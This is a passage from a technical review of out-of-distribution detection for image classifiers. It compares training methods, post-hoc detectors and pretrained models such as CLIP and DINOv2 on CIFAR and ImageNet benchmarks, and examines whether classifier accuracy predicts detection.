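| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66% | 83.54% | 91.16% |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07% | 80.78% | 89.73% |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12% | 74.44% | 84.70% |
| ImageNet-200 | AP | 86.71% | 82.47% | 90.54% |

On CIFAR-10, triplet loss improves detection of both near and far images but lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. AP loss gets nearly the same detection scores without that drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, triplet loss matches cross-entropy on far images but loses 8 points of accuracy and 4 points of near AUROC. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets become harder to form as the number of classes grows.

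On CIFAR-100, by contrast, prototype loss is a point more accurate than cross-entropy but about a point worse at near detection. Cross-entropy has the highest near AUROC on both larger datasets, and Genç and colleagues recommend it as the default.

However, the detection score varied with the objective. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, and the others used the MSP or the entropy of the probabilities. The choice of score may matter as much as the objective. On CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy network has a far AUROC of 80.46% with entropy, while Zhang and colleagues' ordinary classifier, also a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy, scored 77.76% with the MSP. That gap is wider than the one between cross-entropy and prototype loss.

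### Augmentation can improve both

Data augmentation trains a classifier on altered copies of its images to improve classification, but it can also improve detection. AugMix, which blends a clean photograph with altered versions of itself, improved both on ImageNet-1K in Zhang and colleagues' results. Accuracy rose from 76.18% to 77.63%. With ASH as the detector, near AUROC rose from 78.17% to 82.16% and far AUROC from 95.74% to 96.05%. With MSP, near AUROC rose less, from 76.02% to 77.49%.

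Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images lead the network to rely on features tied to an object's identity rather than on incidental patterns, which unseen images may also contain. That would help both classification and out-of-distribution detection.

The ImageNet-200 results show that a particular detector can perform worse with a more accurate classifier. The table lists the classifiers by accuracy.

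| Training | ID accuracy | MSP near | ASH near | ASH far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMixup | 87.25% | 84.13% | 79.38% | 92.74% |
| AugMix | 87.01% | 83.49% | 82.87% | 94.66% |
| RandAugment | 86.58% | 83.17% | 81.56% | 94.53% |
| Ordinary | 86.37% | 83.34% | 82.38% | 93.90% |
| PixMix | 85.79% | 82.15% | 81.36% | 95.01% |
| DeepAugment | 85.00% | 81.39% | 80.61% | 93.84% |
| StyleAugment | 83.41% | 80.99% | 80.65% | 93.70% |

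With the MSP, the classifiers rank in the same order by near AUROC as by accuracy, except for RandAugment and the ordinary classifier. With ASH, the most accurate classifier has the lowest near AUROC, and PixMix, the fifth most accurate, has the highest far AUROC.

RegMixup trains a network on blends of two photographs as well as on unblended ones. Frequent training on two objects at once may spread the network's evidence over many weaker activations, which ASH removes. This is only a guess, and on ImageNet-1K, RegMixup left ASH's near-OOD AUROC almost unchanged, at 78.45%.

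### Why post-hoc detectors usually cost no accuracy

The MSP and KNN don't change the classifier's labels. ReAct and ASH change the features, but a system can keep its original labels by computing the last stage twice, using the original features for the label and the altered ones for the detection score. Detection then leaves accuracy unchanged but takes extra time. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet, ReAct added little to the running time, while ASH and KNN were among the detectors that could increase it by orders of magnitude.

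Accuracy can change if the classifier also uses the altered features to choose the label. Suppose the cat logit is the first feature and the dog logit is the sum of the second and third. A cat photograph with features 6, 2.5 and 2.5 has logits of 6 for cat and 5 for dog. ReAct with a ceiling of 2 lowers all three features to 2, so the logits become 2 for cat and 4 for dog, and the classifier wrongly chooses dog. Such errors should be uncommon if the ceiling is high, because few known images will have a feature above it that decides the label.

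Pruning can cause a similar error when the evidence for a class is spread across several features. Suppose four features have values 4, 2, 2 and 2, where the first supports cat and the other three support dog. The cat logit is 4 and the dog logit is 6, so the classifier predicts dog. If the detector keeps only the largest feature, the dog logit falls to 0 and the prediction changes to cat. This risk grows as a detector prunes more features. The benchmark lists the same accuracy for every post-hoc detector, so it doesn't show how often either kind of error happens.

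SCALE avoids most of the problem by multiplying all of an image's features by the same positive factor $s$. If $a_k$ is the weighted sum of the original features for class $k$, and $b_k$ is the constant that most networks add to it, the new logit is

$$z_k = s\,a_k + b_k$$

Scaling the features can change the order of the classes only because of the constants, and only when classes are nearly tied. If cat has $a=10$ and $b=0.3$ while dog has $a=10.2$ and $b=0$, cat leads by 10.3 to 10.2. Doubling the features doubles only $a$, which puts dog ahead by 20.4 to 20.3. Taking the label from the original features removes this risk.

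SCALE and outlier exposure both reach a near AUROC of 84.84% on ImageNet-200, but outlier exposure needed 800 extra classes of training images and lost half a point of accuracy. ISH, a training-based companion to SCALE, rescales the weight updates so that some known images influence training more than others. Because ISH changes the weights, it lacks SCALE's guarantee that the predicted labels stay the same.

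## Studies of many classifiers: whether accuracy predicts detection

Someone choosing among trained classifiers can easily look up each one's accuracy, but seldom how well it detects unseen classes. The choice would be simpler if accuracy predicted detection. Several teams have tested this by comparing trained networks, and their results range from a near-perfect positive correlation to a negative one. They use two kinds of correlation, both running from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well two rankings agree.

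### Evidence that better classifiers detect better

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that classify their known classes more accurately also tend to be better at detecting new ones, although a very tight fit to the known classes might be expected to hurt detection. They trained a small convolutional network on several datasets, including MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and each time left out some classes as the unseen ones. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, 20 classes were known and 180 unseen. They compared the MSP with two versions of ARPL, a training-based detector, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC.

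That figure probably overstates the link, because the datasets differ in difficulty. Digits are easy to classify and unseen digits are easy to flag, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet. Pooling the two datasets would produce a positive correlation even if accuracy had no effect on detection within either one.

Vaze and colleagues also improved the classifiers with longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing. The MSP's AUROC rose from a previously published 57.7% to 82.7% on Tiny ImageNet, and from 67.7% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10. After similar improvements to ARPL, its stronger version and the plain maximum logit differed by only 0.03 points on average. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better classifiers. But the stronger augmentation could also have helped detection in ways unrelated to accuracy.

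For ImageNet, the team compared ready-made classifiers from five families: three convolutional ones (VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet), vision transformers, and MLP-Mixer, which is neither convolutional nor a transformer. The unseen images came from the easy and hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

| Classifiers compared | Pearson correlation, easy split | Pearson correlation, hard split |
|---|---|---|
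| All families | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNets only | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The vision transformer departed from the trend on both splits. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the supposedly unseen classes.

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Minimising the usual training loss on unlimited data would give perfect calibration, so a classifier with a lower test error should be closer to that ideal. Its low confidence should therefore be a better sign of a new class. This last step is weak because calibration concerns only the known classes, and a perfectly calibrated classifier of cats and dogs could still assign any confidence to an image of a fox.

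### 525 pretrained ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 publicly available classifiers with the MSP. They took unseen classes from ImageNet-21K and removed those that overlap with known classes or usually appear beside them. For example, they removed "pool table" because "pool ball" is a known class.

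For each classifier, they measured its average confidence on 150 images of every unseen class and sorted the classes by the result. They then picked 11 groups of 1,000 classes each, from level 0 (easiest) to level 10 (hardest), and tested the classifier on 50 other images per class. Zhang and colleagues object to this classifier-specific sorting.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. It stayed between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8, but was only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers. Some weakening is expected there, because other differences between networks matter more when accuracies are close together.

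Galil and colleagues also measured how well each classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This measure had a correlation with detection of 0.4 to 0.5 over all the classifiers and 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate fifth, where it predicted detection better than accuracy did.

Even the most accurate classifiers did poorly on the hardest cases. All 525 mistook most viceroy butterflies for monarchs, a known class that viceroys closely resemble, and detection at level 10 was close to chance.

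Replacing the MSP with the maximum logit worsened detection for most classifiers, but improved it by 10.6% for the best one, a large vision transformer called ViT-L/32-384. The correlation of 0.65 therefore applies specifically to detection with the MSP. Some of the correlation may also come from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which improved detection in Galil and colleagues' matched comparisons. If such pretraining also raises accuracy, it would strengthen the correlation, partly because the network would already have seen the "unseen" classes.

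*A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), by Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, studies classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, which tend to lower accuracy. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the study found a positive relation between accuracy and detection on small datasets, but almost entirely for known images that the classifier labelled correctly. Detectors often confused misclassified known images with unseen ones. Detectors may therefore mostly be finding the classifier's mistakes, which would make them look better when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

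### A negative relation on large datasets

By contrast, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) later found in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that detection improves as accuracy rises on small datasets but worsens as accuracy rises on large ones.

The evidence for both trends is weak. Wang and colleagues fitted each to only four training methods: ordinary training, ARPL, and outlier exposure (OE) with each of two outlier collections. With the MSP as the score, the CIFAR-10 results they list give a Pearson correlation of about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance with only four points. Three of the four methods also train specifically for detection, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary classifiers.

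The large-scale tests are also unusual because they include corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes, which the detector is supposed to flag. A classifier that handles such pictures well may treat them as familiar and therefore score lower.

Wang and colleagues recognise this tension and propose a measure for it, outlier-aware accuracy (OAA). An image counts as a success in either of two cases: the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly, or the detector rejects it, the image really is shifted, and the classifier would have mislabelled it. At threshold $i$,

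$$\text{OAA}_i = \frac{n_i^{\text{accepted, right label}} + n_i^{\text{rejected, shifted, wrong label}}}{n^{\text{all test images}}}$$

The final score is the average over many thresholds. Suppose a classifier correctly labels five of six ordinary photographs and two of four sketches. A detector that accepts everything gets 7 out of 10. One that rejects all four sketches also gets 7, with 5 for the photographs and 2 for the mislabelled sketches. One that rejects only the two mislabelled sketches gets 9. AUROC would be highest for the detector that separates all the sketches from the photographs, even though it rejects two that the classifier labels correctly.

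AUROC and outlier-aware accuracy can also give different results when comparing real detectors. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the maximum logit beat the MSP at detecting corrupted and restyled images, with an average AUROC of 77.3% against 72.6%, but their outlier-aware accuracies were almost equal, at 0.658 and 0.661. Outlier-aware accuracy is simpler for images of new classes, because no label can be right and every rejection counts as a success.

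### One architecture trained in 56 ways

The studies discussed so far compare networks that differ in several respects at once. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues hold the architecture and training images fixed. All 56 of their classifiers are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet-1K, and none was optimised for detection.

The classifiers include one ordinary network, 15 from adversarial training (which uses images altered to fool the network), 22 trained with various augmentations, and seven from contrastive or self-supervised learning. Another ten use modern recipes that combine several improvements, and one has random filters that stay fixed during training. Krumpl and colleagues tested each network with 21 post-hoc detectors. They tuned the adjustable detectors separately for each network, so that settings chosen for ordinary training would not disadvantage networks trained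 in other ways.

The eight test sets form four groups. The near and far groups are the ones in OpenOOD v1.5. The extreme group contains MNIST digits and the small clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and the synthetic group contains the artificial images from NINCO's unit tests.

Detection improved with accuracy up to the ordinary network's 76.19% (Spearman correlation 0.38). Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.082, and over the whole range it was 0.04. The table shows some of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets.

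| Training | ID accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, least accurate version | 54.55% | 70.62% |
| Ordinary | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| Modern recipe A2 | 79.86% | 86.74% |
| Modern recipe A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| Modern recipe A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

The correlation of −0.082 is very weak, despite the drop of almost 15 points from the ordinary network to TorchVision 2, because Krumpl and colleagues calculated it from thousands of pooled results, one for each combination of network, detector and test group. Most of the variation among those results comes from other sources, such as the difference between SSB-hard and handwritten digits, and it hides the effect of accuracy.

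Accuracy barely predicts how one detector will do on one test, but it correlates more strongly with each network's average result. Calculated from the averages that Krumpl and colleagues list, the Spearman correlation with accuracy is about 0.96 for the adversarially trained networks and −0.58 for the 27 networks with accuracy at or above 76.19%. Among those 27, the more accurate networks tended to have lower averages.

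Much of that decline reflects differences between kinds of training. The networks trained with modern recipes are the most accurate group, but on average their detection is well below the ordinary network's. Among those ten networks alone, the correlation between accuracy and detection is only about −0.16. Krumpl and colleagues also found that, in the pooled results, detection correlated significantly with accuracy only among the adversarially trained networks. A1 and A1h have nearly the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 9 points.

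Calibration did not predict detection well either, despite Vaze and colleagues' argument. Krumpl and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of −0.17 with AUROC. This correlation, too, came mostly from the adversarially trained networks.

### Near sets vary least between networks

The rise and fall appeared in all four test groups. Near-OOD images were the hardest, as usual, and had the smallest spread between the best and worst results. The spread was larger for the extreme and synthetic groups, where the choice of training could decide whether a detector worked well or failed.

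The networks differed most on very unfamiliar images, such as digits and blank squares, which seems odd. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the final layer may have discarded the simple visual information that distinguishes these images, and that how much it discarded depends on the training. GRAM, a detector that compares activation statistics at many layers with those of the training images, stayed reliable on both groups.

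A breakdown of the variance in AUROC is consistent with this. The test group accounted for 34% of the variance, the pairing of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. Without the near group, the pairing's share rose to about a third. Near-OOD images are so hard for every combination that including them obscures how much the pairing matters for the other groups.

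### Which detectors lose most, and why

The fall above 76.19% was steep for SCALE and ReAct, negligible for GRAM and GEN, and absent for KLM. GEN uses the softmax probabilities, and KLM is also based on the classifier's output. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, because it does very well on many of them. GRAM came second with 6.54 and was more consistent.

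Krumpl and colleagues trace the losses to augmentations that mix photographs. MixUp blends two images and their labels, so a picture that is 60% cat and 40% dog gets those proportions as its target. CutMix pastes a piece of one photograph onto another and divides the label similarly. TorchVision 2 uses both, with label smoothing and other additions.

These targets discourage the large logits that ordinary training rewards. For the blended picture, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and a larger gap increases the loss. A network trained on many such pictures learns to produce smaller logits, which reduces the contrast between known and unseen images that many detectors need.

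The table compares four networks. The first three rows describe the features of known images relative to the ordinary network, and the last two give results on the iNaturalist plants. The FPR95 figures come from a version of the OpenOOD code, so they probably show the share of known images wrongly flagged.

| | Ordinary | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance of features | 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
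| Average feature length | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| FPR95, maximum logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| FPR95, ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

Krumpl and colleagues describe the features as increasingly compressed. Their length and spread do shrink, but with TorchVision 2 the remaining variation covers about twice as many dimensions as with ordinary training, and the share of near-zero activations is over a hundred times as large. ReAct depends on unseen images having a few abnormally large activations to clip, and that pattern fades as the mixing gets stronger. Detectors based on distances or broader statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, depend less on the size of particular activations, and their performance fell less.

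RegMixup, which trains on both blended and unblended photographs, fits the explanation. It averaged 88.14%, four points above MixUp and only one below the ordinary network. But four networks are limited evidence for a link between feature statistics and detection, and TorchVision 2 changes several things besides the mixing.

Wang and colleagues had seen a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Adding MixUp to a ResNet-18 raised accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81% but lowered the energy score's average AUROC on six other datasets from 94.53% to 83.48%. In their open-set tests, where most of the unseen classes came from the same or a closely related dataset, the average rose only slightly, from 90.34% to 90.59%. MixUp therefore worsened detection only on the images that are usually easier to detect.

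### Do detectors only find misclassified images?

Krumpl and colleagues tested the suggestion from the label-noise study by splitting the known images into those the classifier labels correctly and those it mislabels. They calculated an AUROC for each part against the same OOD images. A third AUROC measures how well the score separates the correctly labelled images from the mislabelled ones. The table gives averages over the 56 networks and four test groups.

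| Detector | Correct against OOD | Incorrect against OOD | Correct against incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

All three detectors separate correctly classified images from OOD images about equally well. MSP does much worse on misclassified images, which, like OOD images, often have low confidence. GRAM's score is unrelated to whether the classifier is right. This helps GRAM find new classes but makes it useless for catching mistakes on images from known classes.

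The split also shows how accuracy can raise AUROC without any improvement in detection. AUROC is an average over pairs of one known and one OOD image, and if the classifier's accuracy is $a$, a share $a$ of those pairs contains a correctly labelled known image. So

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

If accuracy rises by 5 points and the two AUROCs on the right stay the same, the MSP's overall AUROC rises by $0.05 \times (90.72 - 67.70) \approx 1.2$ points. KNN's rises by about 0.3 points and GRAM's does not change. In a study that uses only the MSP, this effect alone therefore produces a small positive correlation between accuracy and AUROC.

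The built-in effect is too small to explain the rise that Krumpl and colleagues found. Averaged over all 21 detectors, the gap between correctly and incorrectly classified images is about 10 points of AUROC. Going from the network with 54.55% accuracy to the one with 76.19% would then add about 2 points, but the actual difference is more than 18. The weakest network must therefore also be worse at separating the same kinds of image.

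The AUROCs for correct and incorrect images are also correlated across networks and detectors (Spearman correlation 0.87). On the ordinary network, all 21 detectors separated misclassified known images from OOD images significantly better than chance. Some other pairings of network and detector came close to chance, so the suspicion is justified for those pairings but not for detectors in general.

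### Why the studies disagree

The results probably differ mainly because the studies compare different ways of raising accuracy, so each correlation can be correct for the networks it was measured on. The ResNets in Vaze and colleagues' study belong to one family and presumably differ mostly in size, whereas those of Krumpl and colleagues have the same size and differ in training. A larger network may learn finer distinctions between classes, which should help it detect a new class. CutMix also raises accuracy, but it weakens the signals that many detectors use.

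The result also depends on the range of accuracy among the classifiers studied. Krumpl and colleagues found a positive relation only up to the accuracy of the ordinary network, and Galil and colleagues found a much weaker correlation among the best classifiers. A sample with many poorly trained networks will therefore tend to show a positive relation.

The choice of detector also favors a stronger link between accuracy and detection in Galil and colleagues' main result than in Krumpl and colleagues'. Galil and colleagues use the MSP, which has a built-in advantage for accurate classifiers, while Krumpl and colleagues average over 21 detectors, including several whose performance collapses on classifiers trained with modern recipes. The test sets differ too. Vaze and colleagues took their unseen ImageNet classes from the larger ImageNet database, as did Galil and colleagues, but six of Krumpl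 and colleagues' eight test sets are outside the near group.

Contamination of SSB-hard can lower a better classifier's score, so it may add to the decline on near sets. It can't explain the decline on NINCO's synthetic images, which contain no objects, or the positive correlations, which it would weaken.

None of these studies varies accuracy alone, so none can show that accuracy itself improves or harms detection. Strong adversarial training lowers both accuracy and detection performance, AugMix raises both, and CutMix raises one and lowers the other. In each case, the training method is more likely than accuracy to have caused the change in detection.

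It is less certain whether the later decline extends beyond ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K, which were more accurate but again showed no better detection. Distance-based detectors and GRAM maintained their performance on these models, while detectors that reshape activations did much worse.

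## Experiments with large pretrained models

Most of the CIFAR classifiers described so far were trained only on the images of their own task. A developer can instead start with a network already trained on a much larger collection, and either fine-tune it by continuing its training on the task's images or freeze it and train only a new final layer. Either way, the features come partly from thousands of other kinds of object, so they may separate an unseen class that training on the task alone would not teach the network to distinguish.

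### Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that large-scale pretraining can substantially improve near-OOD detection. At the time, the best AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was about 85%, although several detectors already reached about 99% on house numbers. They fine-tuned vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and used the Mahalanobis score, which raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 96%. They also sorted the images by eye themselves and estimated that people would score about the same.

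The table shows their results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. BiT is a family of large ResNets.

| Pretrained network | ID accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT, larger | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| Vision transformer | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
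| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |
| ResNet and transformer hybrid | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K doesn't fully explain the plain transformer's near AUROC. The larger BiT was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K and is slightly more accurate, but its near AUROC is 5 points lower with the Mahalanobis score and 8 points lower with the MSP. The MLP-Mixer, which is not a transformer, does almost as well as a transformer.

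Fort and colleagues then gave the detector a few examples of the outliers. They trained a small classifier on the hybrid network's features to recognize the 100 known classes and the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and used the total probability on the known classes as the score. One image per outlier class, ten images in all, raised AUROC to 98.70%, and ten per class raised it to 99.46%. Without first fine-tuning the network on CIFAR-100, they reached only 88.73% with one image per class.

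The few-image result shows how little data a pretrained network needs to learn a new class. It is weaker evidence about unknown classes, because the example images and the test images come from the same ten classes. OpenOOD v1.5 does not allow this overlap in outlier exposure. Training on such examples does suit a team that keeps collecting the outliers its system encounters and wants to detect similar ones later.

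### What counts as unseen after pretraining

A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already been trained on some of the classes used as near-OOD. ImageNet-21K includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 may flag a frog as OOD partly because its pretraining included labelled frogs. The overlap is even clearer for SSB-hard, whose classes come from ImageNet-21K.

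The usual reply is that what counts as unseen depends on the task. The formal definition in Zhang and colleagues compares a set of images and labels only with the task's distribution. The set is out-of-distribution if nearly all of it lies where that distribution has zero probability, as with cars for an animal classifier. The definition doesn't depend on how the network learned its features. An app that identifies 100 species should flag any other species, whether or not the pretraining images included it, and its users are better off if those images did include it.

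That reply is right about which images a detector should flag, but it doesn't show how far the scores generalise. An AUROC of 96% on frogs and airplanes is good evidence that a detector will flag common objects, which any large image collection will contain, but much weaker evidence that it will flag a newly discovered species or a factory defect that nobody has photographed.

The direct test would be to pretrain the same large network twice, once with the test classes removed. None of the image experiments in this section does that. The transformer pretrained without labels is only a partial test, because leaving out the labels doesn't remove pictures of the test classes. At nearly the same accuracy, its Mahalanobis AUROC was about 4 points below that of the transformer pretrained with labels, though still above the earlier best of 85%.

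Another of Fort and colleagues' experiments, on DNA sequences, is a cleaner control. The known classes were ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unseen classes were 60 groups discovered after 2016. Pretraining used unlabelled sequences from the known groups and from 60 others discovered in between, but none from the unseen groups. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 64.75% to 77.49%, and accuracy from 85.93% to 89.84%. Overlap with the unseen classes can't explain these gains, though some of the improvement may come from replacing a convolutional network with a transformer, and DNA is very different from photographs.

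*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) lists ImageNet scores for 42 frozen models, including five designs tested both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table gives AUROC averaged over the two near and three far sets for ImageNet-1K. The Mahalanobis score is Müller and Hein's version, which scales features to length one.

| Design | Mahalanobis, without → with 21K | MSP, without → with 21K |
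|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.6% → 92.7% | 82.7% → 87.5% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 87.7% → 91.2% | 83.0% → 81.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 90.1% → 92.4% | 82.4% → 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.0% → 93.4% | 81.5% → 88.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 90.0% → 93.6% | 83.2% → 89.3% |

The Mahalanobis score improved by 2 to 5 points in every pair. We can't tell from these averages how much of the gain is due to overlap. If all of it came from SSB-hard, AUROC on that set would have had to rise by roughly 12 to 26 points, which is large but possible.

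### Using class names to detect the unknown

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images from the task.

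The simplest CLIP detector, MCM, is the MSP with similarities in place of logits. Write $s_i$ for the cosine similarity between the picture and the $i$-th of $K$ known names, and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how sharply the score responds:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Adding names of other things gives an unfamiliar picture somewhere else to go. If $n_j$ is the similarity to the $j$-th of $M$ added names, the score becomes the share of probability that stays with the known ones:

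$$S_{\text{names}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

The choice of names matters a great deal. In this made-up example, the known classes are cat and truck, and $\tau = 0.05$.

| | Cat photo | Leopard photo |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "cat" | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Similarity to "truck" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Similarity to "leopard" | 0.25 | 0.30 |
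| Similarity to "stapler" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MCM score | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Score with "leopard" added | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Score with "stapler" added | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Adding "leopard" separates the two photos widely. Adding "stapler" leaves them almost level, so ordinary variation between pictures could easily reverse their order.

Fort and colleagues tested the ideal case, in which the detector gets the real names of the outlier classes. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 69.49% to 94.68%. For CIFAR-100 against house numbers, the single word "number" raised it from 93.05% to 99.67%. They report the same 94.68% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but this adds no new evidence. When the detector uses both lists of names, swapping the known and unseen sets turns each score $S$ into $1-S$, which leaves every comparison between a known and an unseen image unchanged.

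In practice nobody has a list of the unfamiliar classes that will appear, so NegLabel, a widely used later method, takes thousands of words from WordNet whose text vectors are far from those of the known class names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) points out that NegLabel chooses these words by comparing text with text, whereas the detector compares text with pictures. In one example, a picture of a triceratops can match "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than its own name.

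The paper's own method, InterNeg, therefore chooses words by their distance from pictures. It averages the image vectors of 16 known pictures per class and keeps a word only if the word is further from every class's average than that class's name is. It then takes the 2,000 words with the largest total margin. During testing, it also turns pictures that it confidently rejects into artificial text vectors and adds those to the list.

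Both rules favour words far from the known classes. This probably limits how well they work on near-OOD images, because they pass over words like "leopard".

*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model that can also read images to suggest outlier names, using different procedures for near and far outliers. For near outliers, the model gets a typical picture of each known class. This worked badly for far outliers because the suggestions stayed too close to the picture, so for those the method starts from broad categories, generates a picture of something outside them, and asks for names based on that picture. The near test uses small subsets of ImageNet-1K instead of SSB-hard and NINCO, so it doesn't show how the method would do on the standard near group.

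### CLIP and DINOv2 on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier of the same transformer size, using the MSP and the maximum logit. CLIP was clearly better on the far group, but the results on the near group were inconclusive. The researchers considered it too early to draw a conclusion because few existing detectors work with zero-shot CLIP.

Even the advantage on far tests may depend on the set-up. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports a far AUROC of 84.77% for MCM, slightly below the 86.04% that the ordinary ViT-B/16 reached with the MSP in OpenOOD v1.5. Zhang and colleagues combined many phrasings of each class name, while the later paper uses a single template, which may account for some of the difference.

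DINOv2 gave a clearer result. It is a transformer trained on a large image collection without labels or captions, so it needs a final layer to classify images. Zhang and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features. The resulting model was more accurate than the ordinary classifier and better at detecting both near and far out-of-distribution images. Its lead in detection held when restyled images counted as in-distribution.

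The figures from De la Jara and colleagues are consistent with this. Averaged over the five ImageNet-1K test sets, the MSP scored 88.2% with DINOv2 and 82.7% with a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-1K. But DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored only 83.5%. With the Mahalanobis score, DINOv2 reached 91.3% and DINOv3 85.6%, while the ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels reached 92.7%. A transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures reached 61.8%. Evidently, the pretraining task matters as well as the number of images.

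### Is the near gap closing?

The next table gives near and far AUROC on ImageNet-1K, as listed in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*. All the CLIP methods use the same ViT-B/16 version. AdaNeg extends NegLabel by storing test images that it has judged confidently, and LAPT trains the phrases that surround the class names. The last row is the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix.

| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Gap |
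|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.11% | 84.77% | 24.7 |
| NegLabel | 75.18% | 94.85% | 19.7 |
| AdaNeg | 76.70% | 96.43% | 19.7 |
| LAPT | 82.63% | 94.26% | 11.6 |
| InterNeg | 82.20% | 96.71% | 14.5 |
| ASH on ResNet-50 with AugMix | 82.16% | 96.05% | 13.9 |

The gap between near and far scores has narrowed among CLIP methods, but only to about the level of a good detector on a ResNet-50. InterNeg scores 80.24% on SSB-hard and 84.16% on NINCO, against 96.74% on Textures and 99.71% on iNaturalist. Contamination makes the SSB-hard score hard to interpret, but NINCO has been checked by hand, and InterNeg still scores more than 12 points lower on it than on Textures. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best post-hoc detector on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 86.5% on NINCO.

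InterNeg also has an advantage over most detectors because it learns from the test images as they arrive. Averaged over iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes, its choice of words alone raised NegLabel's AUROC from 94.21% to 94.56%, and adding the rejected images raised it to 97.43%. No such breakdown is given for the near group. An image's score also depends on which images came before it. Over five random orders, near AUROC ranged from 81.50% to 82.59%.

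Further gains from frozen models have been mostly on far out-of-distribution tests. De la Jara and colleagues track how an image's features change from layer to layer and add a penalty when the changes are unusual for its apparent class. The table gives mean FPR95 with and without this penalty for 38 models on the two CIFAR and two ImageNet benchmarks.

| Score | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
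| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length one | 42.9% → 40.8% | 24.8% → 19.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% → 38.0% | 24.1% → 13.7% |
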